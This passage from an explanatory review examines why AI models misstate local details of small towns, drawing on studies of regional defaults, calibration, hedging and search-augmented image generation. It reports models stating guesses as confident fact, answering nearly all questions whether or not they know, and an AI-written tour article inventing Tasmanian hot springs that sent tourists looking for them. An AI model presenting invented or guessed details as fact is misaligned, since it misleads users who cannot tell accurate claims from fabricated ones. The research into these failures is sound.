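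| Majority vote of all 27 models | 12.3 points | Little gain |
| Estimate from a damage-detection program in the prompt | 8.2 or 9.4 points, depending on the program | Needs a separate program |

Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge made them less likely to report any damage. Asking the same question five times hardly helped, because the models repeated the error. Their median stated confidence was 85 out of 100 for false reports caused by the name and 90 for correct ones. Specialised training did not reliably fix the problem either. The place name affected GeoChat, a model fine-tuned on satellite images, six times as much as it affected the general model GeoChat was built from.

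The detection programs worked better than most prompts, and detection of real damage fell by only 4.3 points in models that could call one themselves. But when Chen and colleagues put the true share of damaged buildings in the prompt, as a perfect program would, naming the place and date still raised false reports by 6.6 points.

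## What changes when local knowledge is supplied

Supplying facts doesn't always correct a model, as Chen and colleagues found with their satellite images, but a model's response to extra information can help show why it got a place wrong. A model that never learned about the giant fiddle in Sydney, Nova Scotia, needs to be given that fact. If it did learn about the fiddle but still answers "a lighthouse", a clearer question or a change to its activations should be enough to correct it.

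Telling a model about the fiddle would correct its answer whether it lacked that knowledge or had it but didn't use it, so a correct answer can't show which was the case. Adding "on Cape Breton Island" to the question, or asking the model to think about the place before it answers, supplies no facts about the waterfront. If the fiddle then appears, the model must have learned about it already.

### Stating the country

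Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) ran tests of this kind for whole countries in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. When they asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered orange, the usual colour in the United States. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green.

Researchers gave seven models questions with two possible answers, one American and one from France, Russia, Turkey or Bangladesh. Some questions offered only two first names or two cities. The researchers asked the questions in the local language, and also in English after a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". Models usually chose the local answer at least 10 percentage points more often when the prompt stated the country than when it was only in the local language. The largest gap was 68 points, for Aya-8B and Bengali. Larger models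 had smaller gaps. The gap was 37 points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 20 for the 70-billion version. Putting one local word before the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, removed much of the gap.

When the prompt gave no country, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions, so some of its gap reflects caution rather than an American default.

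Veselovsky and colleagues also tried steering, much as Khanuja and colleagues did. They steered Gemma-2-9B by adding the difference between its average activations for prompts with and without a stated country. In a further test, they instead added the average of the other countries' differences. The table shows how often the model chose the local answer.

| Country | Local language only | Steered with the country's own difference | Steered with other countries' differences | Country stated in the prompt |
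|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1% | 77.7% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| France | 59.7% | 67.2% | 63.8% | 89.5% |
| Russia | 55.1% | 74.4% | 69.1% | 85.8% |
| Turkey | 56.0% | 70.1% | 67.8% | 91.3% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the language alone helped very little. The other countries' differences contain nothing about Turkey, yet they raised the Turkish score by 12 points. They might just push the model away from American answers, but Veselovsky and colleagues found a similar improvement when each option came from a different culture.

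This is good evidence that the models had learned more than they used, but weaker evidence about what they had learned. Choosing "Mohammed" over "George" as a likely name in Bangladesh takes only a rough idea of the region, so stating the country may have replaced a global default with a regional one. Offering an Indian or Pakistani answer beside the Bangladeshi one would show whether the model knew anything more specific.

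The models wrote 30 versions of each of 24 short stories. The versions resembled each other more when the prompt gave the country, and a language model judged them more stereotypical. Steering left the stories nearly as varied as they were when the prompt gave no country.

### Working out the country and not using it

Users often don't say where they are from, but a conversation may contain clues. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* tested whether models use them. In one conversation, a customer gives a name and phone number in the format of one of ten countries, then asks what temperature a thermometer in a photo shows. A French customer should get an answer in Celsius and an American one in Fahrenheit. The test had 3,672 conversations about temperature, distance, speed, room size and price. The models included Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and versions of Qwen, Gemma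 and Llama.

With one clue, the best model from each family could name the user's country about 80% of the time, and with two clues almost always. The share of answers in the right unit started at 30% to 60% with no clues, because a model can often guess a plausible unit. That share rose much more slowly as clues were added, even though the prompt asked for an answer that suited the user's cultural background. When the researchers told the models to work out the background first and then answer, the larger ones used the right unit about as often as they could name the country, but the smaller ones still used it less often.

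The models certainly had the knowledge here, since any of them can state that France uses Celsius. Instructing them to reason in steps removed most of the errors without adding any facts. But national units are among the best-documented facts about any country, so we can infer little from this result about places for which a model has hardly any material.

Without clues, the models' defaults were mixed. When they named a country at all, it was most often the United States, and they gave prices in dollars, but they preferred metric units, which Americans mostly don't use. A model that gives an obscure town a US price and a speed limit in kilometres per hour may be drawing on two different defaults.

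### A local style learned from 312 pictures

A study of Shanghai's architecture provides evidence of missing knowledge. The city's Haipai style mixes Chinese and Western forms and grew up after Shanghai opened to foreign trade in 1843. In *From Remembering to Shaping*, Yang, Nah and colleagues (2026) had nine pairs of people build a street in central Shanghai in virtual reality. All 18 had lived, worked or studied in the city for at least three years. They described each building aloud, the image model FLUX.1-dev drew it, and another program turned the picture into a 3D model.

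The basic image model could not draw shikumen houses (the stone-gated terraces of Shanghai's lanes) or materials such as granitic plaster. It often produced what the researchers call a "Chinatown" look, with lanterns, sharply upturned roof brackets and a lot of red. Adding more detail to the prompts did not solve the problem, which suggests that the model lacked the knowledge rather than failing to use it.

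The researchers had prepared for this by training a LoRA, a small set of added parameters that adjusts a model without changing the original ones, on 312 pictures of Haipai buildings. That number isn't comparable with Verma and colleagues' imitation threshold, which counts pictures scattered through a model's original training data. One pair had complained that the basic model's output didn't look like Shanghai. When they used the LoRA and asked, "Help me generate a red restaurant", the model produced a two-storey building in a retro Shanghai style, and they were satisfied.

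The comparison wasn't controlled. Participants could ask for the LoRA whenever they liked, and the researchers didn't count how often either version got the style right. Their software also added the words "Shanghai building" to prompts for the LoRA, so part of the improvement may come from a stronger place cue. Running the basic model with the same words would show whether it does.

A LoRA can also replace a national stereotype with a local one, for example by putting Haipai details on every building in Shanghai. This LoRA covered only the Haipai style, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it did not represent all of the city's architecture.

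### Map questions about six cities

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested much finer detail. They wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions per city from OpenStreetMap and Foursquare, two public sources of map data. In a typical question, the model must choose which of two places exists in Beijing, a real library or an invented café, or answer "None of the other options". Other questions cover which places are near each other, which roads cross, or what category a place belongs to.

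They tested 20 models on Beijing. The best, Gemini 2.0 Flash, got 50% right, compared with 36% for random answers. They also reported results for seven models on five other cities, including Cairo, Kabul and Sucre in Bolivia, which they chose as less represented places. The averages below are calculated from their published scores.

| City | Average of seven models | Random answers | Average on questions about how places relate | Random answers on those questions |
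|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 46.2% | 34.4% | 41.4% | 39.3% |
| Beijing | 42.1% | 35.5% | 40.2% | 38.8% |
| London | 39.6% | 36.9% | 36.8% | 37.0% |
| Sucre | 42.3% | 34.7% | 35.1% | 37.5% |
| Kabul | 40.5% | 33.6% | 34.0% | 38.7% |
| Cairo | 40.3% | 36.9% | 35.0% | 40.2% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models make more errors about less represented places. The overall scores support this only in comparison with New York. The models scored as well on Sucre as on Beijing, and worst on London. The results on questions about how places relate fit the conclusion better, since the models did worse than random in Cairo, Kabul and Sucre, though they did not do much better in London.

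A likely reason is that the questions ask about ordinary cafés and roads. Few people write about which two side streets cross, even in London. How well a city is documented may therefore matter less than how well the particular detail is documented.

When models answered wrongly, they chose "None of the other options" more often than an invented place. Wang and colleagues plausibly take this as a sign that the models lacked the knowledge, but a model that faintly recognised a name might also choose that option. The test can't detect regional substitution because a language model invented the wrong options for places, rather than drawing them from real places in a neighbouring city.

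The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on thousands of statements from the same kind of map data, each labelled true or false. The training raises the probability of true statements and lowers that of false ones. They adjusted how far the model could drift from its original behaviour according to the type of question. Accuracy rose from 35.1% to 48.6% on a version of the test that also let models answer "Cannot Determine". Ordinary fine-tuning on urban data brought no gain.

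It isn't clear that the model gained local knowledge. Llama-3.1-405B invented the false places in both the training statements and the test, so the trained model may have learned to recognise the kind of name that Llama makes up. Its score rose by 17 points on questions about whether places exist but by only 6 on questions about how places relate, as one would expect if it had learned to recognise such names. Its score on a general knowledge exam fell from 69.2% to 63.8%. Wang and colleagues report no results for Cairo, Kabul or Sucre after training, so their study can't show whether such training helps where material is scarcest.

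### How an image system looks things up

Training a model on every town would be slow and expensive, and most towns rarely come up. Several recent systems instead search the web each time someone asks for a picture, such as one of a university building in Blacksburg.

1. A language model reads the request and lists the details it is unsure of, such as the building material.
2. It searches the web for text and learns that the material is called Hokie Stone. If the short extracts in the search results aren't enough, it opens the pages.
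3. It searches for pictures using that name.
4. It discards pictures of the wrong thing and crops the rest. Li and colleagues compare each candidate with several sources at this stage.
5. It writes a longer prompt that states what to borrow from each picture, for instance the stone from one and the roofline from another.
6. An image model that accepts reference pictures draws the result, with both the prompt and the pictures guiding each step.

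The instructions for *ToolArtist* also call for searching text before pictures when details of places, clothing or architecture are uncertain. This helps when a place shares its name with a more famous one. A text search can establish that a request is about Sydney in Cape Breton before a picture search for "Sydney waterfront" returns images of Australia.

### What searching adds

In *Gen-Searcher*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to carry out these steps and tested it on 630 prompts that require outside knowledge. The overall score is 40% correct visual details, 40% correct text in the picture, and the remaining 20% following the prompt and looking good. The last two columns cover only visual details in the half of the test that includes geography, architecture, culture and science.

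| Image model | Overall, alone | Overall, with search | Visual details, alone | Visual details, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 15.0 | 31.5 | 6.8 | 26.9 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 31.0 | 47.3 | 14.5 | 36.4 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 50.4 | 53.3 | 39.5 | 45.1 |

Nano Banana Pro gained least, probably because it could already search for text. It lacked reference pictures, and its gain was almost entirely in visual details. Qwen-Image sometimes drew the wrong thing even when the search had found the right information, so some errors come from an inability to draw what the prompt describes, rather than from missing or unused knowledge.

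The scoring may miss errors in local detail because GPT-4.1 compared each picture with a reference picture that Nano Banana Pro had drawn from search results. People checked the test items, but a resident might notice mistakes in the reference pictures that the checkers missed.

Searching can also make pictures worse. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared searching on every prompt with searching selectively. For prompts that depend on knowing what something looks like, the image model Qwen-Image-2 scored 37.2 without search, 45.3 when it always searched and 49.1 when it searched selectively. For prompts it could already handle, constant searching cut its score from 70.7 to 60.4. Some retrieved references overrode details the model had right, and the model copied others almost whole. A request for a street in Blacksburg could produce a copy of one campus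 photograph.

The selective figure overstates the benefit a user would get, because the program made one picture with search and one without, then kept whichever scored better. That is useful for measuring how much search could help, but a user without a scoring program couldn't choose this way.

Wang and colleagues define what a generator knows by this kind of comparison. A piece of knowledge counts as inside the model if, averaged over the prompts that need it,

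quality with search − quality without search < ε

where ε is a small tolerance. The definition works for deciding when to search, but it would treat unused knowledge as missing, since a reference picture could also help a model draw something it had learned and was not using.

None of these papers reports a separate gain for obscure places. Feng and colleagues group geography and architecture with chemistry and sport, and Wang and colleagues' prompts range from game characters to flags. The gains suggest how much search could help with a town like Blacksburg, which has many photographs online, but for a village with only three, that help is limited by what search can find.

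### When nothing local turns up

*World-To-Image* (2025) has a language model choose reference pictures for an image generator, and the model's instructions include "You must select at least one image." If a search for a Nova Scotian village returns only pictures of Halifax and Peggy's Cove, the model must pass at least one of them to the generator. The system would then substitute regional features for local ones even if the image generator had no tendency to do so itself. The instructions also ask for clear, well-composed pictures, which probably favours places that many people have photographed.

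Feng and colleagues' system has a different fallback. If the search model fails to produce a finished prompt, for example because a tool broke down, the image model receives the original request. It then draws what it would have drawn without searching, which for a poorly documented town may again come from the regional prior. A viewer could not tell from the picture that either fallback had been used.

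Checking sources reduces the risk of using the wrong place, but it can't supply a photograph if none exists. Li and colleagues trained a small search model to identify what a request refers to before looking for pictures, and it scored 67.2 for finding references, higher than systems built on much larger models. Their prompts were about things recently in the news, which had at least some coverage. For a village without any, a system could draw a plainer scene and tell the user which details it had no source for. A language model can do this in words, though searching isn't dependable for text either. It had mixed effects on LocalBench's questions about US counties.

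### Which cause for which places

For countries with a great deal of written material, the evidence mostly suggests that models have local knowledge they don't use. Stating the country or asking a model to reason first corrected many errors, and neither added local facts. *The Culture Within* found the same for customs, but naming the country did not close the whole gap between English-speaking and other countries, and missing knowledge may explain some of what remained.

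Models can lack local knowledge even of well-known cities. An image model lacked a usable representation of the lane houses in Shanghai, one of the best-documented cities in the world, and language models did little better than chance on London's streets and shops. Gaps become more likely as questions become more specific. For a small town, they may appear at less specific questions because even its main landmark has little coverage.

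Nobody appears to have run the comparison that would show whether models get details of small towns wrong because they lack the knowledge or because they don't use it. Researchers could choose 200 towns with a range of document counts and ask for the same kinds of detail in three ways: with the town and province named, with an added instruction to recall what the model knows about the town, and with a short local text that contains the answer. If the instruction to recall improved the answers, the model had knowledge it wasn't using. If only the local text improved them, the model most likely lacked the knowledge, though it might also have learned a fact too weakly for any instruction to bring it out. The researchers should also record whether the original wrong answers came from a nearby, better-known town. If those answers disappeared mainly when the model received the text, that would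 be strong evidence that it had been filling gaps in its local knowledge with regional features.

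## Whether models show that they are guessing

A model with no information about the waterfront in Sydney, Nova Scotia, can still make a reasonable guess from what it has learned about the province. The problem is stating that guess as fact, as in the false claim "A lighthouse stands on Sydney's waterfront." If the model instead writes "Lighthouses are common along this coast, but I don't know what stands on Sydney's waterfront," the statement is true and a visitor will know to check. The US Census Bureau's intervals similarly warn readers when local data are thin.

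### Calibration for a local claim

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a forecast 70% chance of rain. Similarly, if a calibrated model attaches 70% confidence to each of 100 statements about small towns, about 70 of them will be true. Kalai and colleagues also use this comparison.

Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort a model's answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps:

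calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 60 right, then gives 100 answers with 50% confidence and gets 45 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.30 and 0.05, so the calibration error is their average, 0.175. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

A model can have a low calibration error over a whole test but a high one on places with little documentation. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers, each with 90% confidence. If it gets 870 of 900 answers about large cities right and 30 of 100 about small towns, its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence. But its accuracy on small towns is 30%, 60 points below its confidence. Calibration on local claims therefore has to be measured separately.

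Calibration also doesn't guarantee that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives 60% confidence to everything and is right 60% of the time has no calibration error, but a reader can't use its confidence to pick out the wrong answers. AUROC measures this separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

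### Questions about US counties

*LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) presents a test of 14,782 questions about 526 US counties. Of these, 6,120 came from the census and other official statistics, on topics such as a county's median household income. A language model wrote the rest from local news articles and posts on local Reddit forums. Its instructions included, as an example of a good question, one about which city programme was at the contract stage in Broomfield, Colorado, in March 2024.

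They asked 13 models from 2024 and 2025 the questions, using prompts that allowed them to express uncertainty. Another language model graded the non-numerical answers, and its grades matched those of human annotators in 96% of a sample. The last column of the table shows the correlation between each model's stated confidence and whether its non-numerical answers were right, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

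| Model | Non-numerical questions right | Numerical questions answered | Numerical questions right | Correlation of confidence with being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 39.8% | 6.2% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 100% | 6.2% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 with web search | 35.6% | 92.0% | 15.5% | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.2% | 100% | 7.5% | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 100% | 12.8% | −0.09 |
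| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 56.8% | 100% | 12.8% | 0.21 |

The best scores were 56.8% on non-numerical questions and 15.5% on numerical ones, both with web search. Without search, every model answered at least 99% of the non-numerical questions, including GPT-4o, which got a third of them right. On the numerical questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all of them and got seven out of eight wrong, while GPT-4o declined to answer most of them.

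Gao and colleagues don't say whether GPT-4o's 6.2% counts unanswered questions as wrong. If it does, GPT-4o gave as many right answers as GPT-4.1 but only about 34 wrong ones per 100 questions, compared with GPT-4.1's 94, so it mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. If the 6.2% covers only answered questions, GPT-4o was no better than chance at choosing which questions to answer.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate model without search, but its stated confidence didn't help identify its correct answers. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was −0.09, so answers with higher stated confidence were, if anything, slightly less likely to be right. GPT-4o was much less accurate, but its confidence was the most informative in the table. A more accurate model therefore doesn't necessarily give readers better warning of its errors.

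The paper reports that search raised Gemini's accuracy by 13.6 points, but this figure compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with search to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, without it. For the same model, accuracy rose 4.3 points with search, from 52.5% to 56.8%. The reported gain of 5.3 points on numerical questions has the same problem, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12.8% both with and without search.

GPT-4.1's non-numerical score fell by 11.4 points when it could search. It left 7.1% of these questions unanswered, which explains at most 7.1 points of the drop. Search must therefore also have replaced some right answers with wrong ones. But it made both models' confidence more informative.

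A regional estimate would help most on the numerical questions, but the marking doesn't distinguish a good estimate from a bad one. An answer counts as right only if it is within 2% of the true figure. If a county's median household income is $58,000, a model that answers $62,000 because that is typical of the surrounding counties is about 7% off and gets the same mark as a model that answers $140,000. It would be fairer to ask models for a range, then check how wide the ranges are and how often they contain the true figure.

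LocalBench shows that the models it tested usually answered local questions whether or not they had the information. It can't show where the wrong answers came from, but many were probably invented, since a model couldn't work out the name of a city programme in Broomfield from what is typical of the region.

### Confidence about local and regional subjects

In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) tested whether models' confidence becomes less reliable on local matters or only in less common languages. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are no longer the newest models, answered 750 English trivia questions, the same questions translated into Marathi (the main language of the Indian state of Maharashtra), and 201 new questions that three native speakers wrote from Marathi news reports. One of the new questions was about where in the city of Nashik a tribunal had halted tree-felling. Kale asked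 each model how likely it was to be right, both before and after it answered.

| Calibration error | GPT-5.4, before answering | GPT-5.4, after answering | Claude Sonnet 4.6, before answering | Claude Sonnet 4.6, after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| The same trivia in Marathi | 0.205 | 0.189 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Local Marathi questions | 0.421 | 0.287 | 0.378 | 0.255 |

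Translation had little effect on GPT-5.4 and some on Claude, but the local questions had a large effect on both. The confidence that the models stated before answering local questions was also almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC scores of 0.52 and 0.56. Both kinds of measure improved once the models had written an answer to assess. Asking for a confidence figure after the answer therefore works better for local claims, though the figure will still be unreliable.

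Kale warns that locality alone can't explain the gap, because the local questions differ from the trivia in other ways. They concern recent news, for example, and people marked them on a sliding scale. A better comparison would match local questions with equally recent and obscure questions about a well-documented place. The calibration error also doesn't distinguish a model that is too cautious from one that is too sure.

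*RegioZH* (2026), which tested how well models understand regional varieties of Chinese, reports that the model GLM often gave high confidence to wrong readings and that its calibration depended strongly on the region. Rescaling the model's probabilities reduced the overconfidence but did not improve its understanding of the regional words.

*Does System One Transfer?* (2026) found the opposite for calibration in a study of sentiment and emotion classification in Indonesia's regional languages. On two of three datasets, a model called Jev had a lower calibration error in the regional languages than in Indonesian, because its confidence fell roughly in step with its accuracy. But its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well, so withholding the least confident answers would remove fewer errors in the regional languages than in Indonesian. Classifying sentiment is a different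 task from recalling a town's landmark, but the result shows that a model's average confidence can roughly match its accuracy for a region while its confidence in a particular answer gives little warning of an error.

Most people never ask a chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage, so its ordinary wording matters more. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models used a hedge such as "probably" in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A hedge gave some warning, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, but so were 40.2% of the answers without one. The reliability of confident wording also varies with language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that when GPT-4o used strongly confident wording on the same exam questions, it was wrong 18% of the time in Mandarin and 11% in English.

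*Wrong with Confidence* also included questions that didn't fully specify their subject, as when a question about "Sydney" names no province or country. A model that answers such a question has to choose a meaning, and 52.0% of the 471 answers were wrong. Only 27 stated what the model had assumed or pointed out that something was missing. A few words such as "assuming you mean Sydney, Australia" would let a reader catch a namesake substitution immediately.

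### How marking rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues trace the lack of warnings to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns from a large body of text, which includes facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. They prove that, for such facts, a model that matches its training text well will have an error rate of at least about the share of facts that appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The date of a village festival is much like a birthday, but nearby villages offer a clue to the shape of the village's roofs.

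A model can still avoid errors after that by learning to say "I don't know", but developers train and compare models with tests that discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong. Under that system, "I don't know" scores 0 and even a poor guess has some chance of scoring 1, so guessing is always the better policy.

They propose that each question should state a confidence target, *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

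*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above 0 only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which is a slip.)

A model asked about a small town often has a third choice, which is to say something true but less specific about the region. Suppose its guess about the town is right 60% of the time, and a statement about the region is right 95% of the time but earns only half a point because it is less useful.

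| Marking scheme | Guess about the town | Statement about the region | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the exact answer counts | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Half a point for the regional statement, no penalty | 0.60 | 0.475 | 0 |
| The same, with a penalty of 3 for errors | −0.60 | 0.325 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the guess scores higher even when the regional statement earns credit. With a penalty of 3, the guess scores 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60, and the regional statement scores 0.475 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.325. Any penalty above about 0.36 points is enough to make the regional statement the better choice.

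The regional option also makes a specific answer harder to justify. A guess about the town is worth making if it has more than a 75% chance of being right when the alternative is "I don't know", but it needs more than an 83% chance when the alternative is a regional statement worth 0.325. Kalai and colleagues say a model should ideally give the most useful response that meets the target. For an obscure town, that will often be a statement about its surroundings.

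A penalty would also change how the models compare on LocalBench. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both score 6.2% on the numerical questions. With 3 points off for each error, GPT-4.1 would average about −2.75 points per question and GPT-4o about −1, whichever way GPT-4o's 6.2% is calculated. Both would have done better by declining every question.

### Answers at several levels of detail

*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduces a test that gives credit for less specific answers. The researchers added coarser correct answers to each of more than 12,000 questions. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, for example, the test accepts Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex or England, and gives the most credit for the town.

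Accepting coarser answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2 models by only about 5 points when they answered in the usual way, because they nearly always gave a specific answer, right or wrong. Yona and colleagues then tried a method that samples several answers to the same question and has a language model state what they have in common. If the sampled birth dates are 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958, the combined answer is "1958". With this method, accepting coarser answers raised accuracy by nearly 20 points.

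The gain was largest for obscure subjects. Exact answers were much less accurate for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had fewer readers, but accuracy stayed roughly the same when correct answers at any level of detail counted. This suggests that models often have rough information about little-known subjects. Yona and colleagues caution that coarse answers are easier to guess. A model could often be right by answering "Russia" for anyone with a Russian-sounding name, and the test would count this guess from the regional prior as knowledge.

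Useful coarse answers are harder to write about a town's features than about a person's birthplace. Someone who asks what stands on the waterfront of Sydney, Nova Scotia, learns nothing from "something in Nova Scotia". Yona and colleagues call an answer trivial if a person could give it from the wording of the question alone, such as "Earth" for a birthplace. A useful coarse answer has to say something about the landmark, such as its link to Cape Breton Island's music, and not just replace a wrong local detail with generic filler.

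The half point for a regional statement in the worked example was an arbitrary value, but Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, give a way to calculate such a value for locations. They measure how far an answer narrows down the possibilities:

value = log(all cities / cities that still fit) / log(all cities)

The set has 1,092 cities. An answer scores 1 point if it names the exact city and half a point if it names a region that contains 33 of the cities. A wrong answer loses 1 point.

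Ellinger and Groh then trained four small models to choose the level of detail themselves. For each question about where or when a well-known person was born or died, they drew 20 answers from the model and found the most specific answer that at least 16 supported. They fine-tuned the model to give that answer directly, or to say "I don't know" if no answer had that much support. The table shows the scores for locations, multiplied by 100, so a model that always named the right city would score 100 and one that never answered would score 0.

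| Model | Ordinary answers | Told to be only as specific as it can be reliably | 20 answers combined | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −34.1 | −33.5 | −34.7 | 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −12.0 | −25.2 | 16.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −19.3 | −17.3 | 18.0 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 19.2 | 33.0 | 19.7 | 16.5 |

The three smallest models initially scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Fine-tuning raised all three above zero but made Gemma, the largest model, slightly worse. A simple instruction worked well only for Gemma. On other kinds of question, fine-tuning often replaced "I don't know" with a wrong answer.

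All four fine-tuned models learned to give coarser answers more often where the original model had been less confident, including on subjects outside their training. Ellinger and Groh warn that such models may give vaguer answers, or none, more often for underrepresented regions. That would be more honest than inventing details, but people there would still get less useful answers.

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, apply the same idea to longer texts, such as a description of a town. Their method has five steps:

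1. The model writes the text, then splits it into single claims.
2. It states its confidence in each claim.
3. For each doubtful claim, it writes a series of less specific versions and rates those too.
4. The program keeps the most specific version above a chosen threshold, or drops the claim if none passes.
5. The model joins the claims into a new text.

With a threshold of 85%, "a granite lighthouse from 1868 stands on the waterfront" might become "the waterfront has a landmark linked to the sea". Across five models and two sets of factual writing tasks, making doubtful claims less specific in this way balanced accuracy and retained information better than deleting them, by up to 35.6% on the study's measure.

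The method depends on the model's own confidence ratings, and Kale's results suggest that these are least reliable for local facts. The test may also overcount errors about small places. Goren and colleagues checked claims against Wikipedia and counted those they found no evidence for as unsupported, so a true detail about a village that Wikipedia barely covers would count as an error.

### When every sample makes the same mistake

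Combining several answers works only if a model that is guessing gives different guesses. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to a lighthouse in Sydney and 10% to a statue. If a researcher draws 15 answers at a temperature of 1, all 15 will name the lighthouse about 21% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, a common choice in such studies, the lighthouse's probability rises to almost 99% and all 15 answers will agree about 83% of the time. This agreement would reflect only a strong expectation about the region, though it would look like strong evidence of knowledge.

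Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared errors that a model repeats in every sample with errors that vary between samples. They drew 15 answers to each trivia or science question at a temperature of 0.5. A detector that relies on disagreement among samples had AUROC scores of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones, which is near chance or worse. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so the errors this method misses may make up a growing share of those that remain.

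Regional substitution should produce many repeated errors, because a strong regional prior gives the same answer each time. This affects Ellinger and Groh's training method, which treats agreement among 16 of 20 samples as support for an answer. If a model wrongly named Halifax's landmark in all 20, fine-tuning would reinforce the error. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that a model may repeatedly give a false answer.

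A second model can help detect errors that the first one repeats. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same error on a question, Llama 3.1-70B repeated that error too in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues used this to build a better detector, which uses a second model's internal activations as it processes the first model's answer. But the questions were general, and two models trained on similar web pages may well share a regional prior. In the satellite-image experiment, even a majority vote of 27 models removed few false reports.

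Users can also check for guessing by changing the town in the question, which requires no access to the model's internals. They could ask what stands on the waterfront in Sydney, then ask the same about several other towns in Nova Scotia. If the answer is always a lighthouse, the model is probably describing the province. The answer may still be right, since several towns may have lighthouses, but getting the same answer repeatedly for Sydney is not evidence of knowledge about Sydney.

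### Pictures have no word for "probably"

An image model has no standard way to mark one part of a picture as a guess, as a writer can hedge one detail in a sentence. If it has learned a good deal about Blacksburg's mountains and almost nothing about the town's university buildings, it still draws both in the same sharp detail, so a viewer can't tell that it guessed the buildings' stone.

A picture also can't easily be vague. A writer who doesn't know the building material can write "stone", but a photorealistic picture has to show a particular colour and texture. A human illustrator might leave a wall blank, sketch it loosely or put it in the distance. An image model could draw loosely if a user asked for a sketch, but the whole picture would normally be loose, so it wouldn't show which parts were doubtful.

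Generating many pictures and comparing them has the same weakness as sampling many answers. If 30 pictures show 30 different building materials, the material is clearly a guess, but if all 30 show red brick, the model may have learned that the buildings are brick or may default to brick for American campuses. Guidance would also hide some of the model's uncertainty by making the pictures more alike.

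A warning would be most practical in the text beside the picture, where a system that searches before drawing could list the details it found no source for. This would depend on the language model's estimate of what the image model can draw, which may be wrong. The warning would also be lost if someone copied the picture without the text.

### Hot springs that don't exist

In 2025, an AI-written article on a tour company's website sent travellers to hot springs in Weldborough, a small settlement in north-eastern Tasmania. Weldborough has never had hot springs, according to Euronews (2026). The article listed them among the seven best in Tasmania for 2026. Ralphs (2026), reporting for CNN, saw screenshots that described the site as a "tranquil haven" in the forest.

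The page appeared in July, and by September tourists were asking Kristy Probert, who owns the Weldborough Hotel, where the springs were. According to The Independent's *Tourists flock to fake hot springs created by AI*, the hotel said they came "in droves". The page had praised the springs' "therapeutic minerals" and included AI-generated images, which looked like a second piece of evidence.

Scott Hennessy, the company's owner, told reporters that it had outsourced some of its material because it didn't have enough staff to write it all. He said the AI content was sometimes "perfect" and sometimes completely wrong, according to The New Daily (2026). Readers had no way to tell from the text or pictures which content was accurate.

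It isn't clear that this was regional substitution. The model may have moved a feature of a better-known spa to Weldborough, or it may have invented the springs to fill a list. Asking for seven hot springs on an island with few of them encourages a model to make some up. A calibrated model would have returned a shorter list.

Even a well-calibrated chatbot might not have protected the tourists, because they read a web page and never used the chatbot. Whoever prepares such a page can delete a "probably" or leave out a confidence score. A less specific sentence is safer to copy. If the model had written only that the forests around Weldborough are good for a quiet walk, the company could have pasted that into its website without sending anyone to look for a pool.
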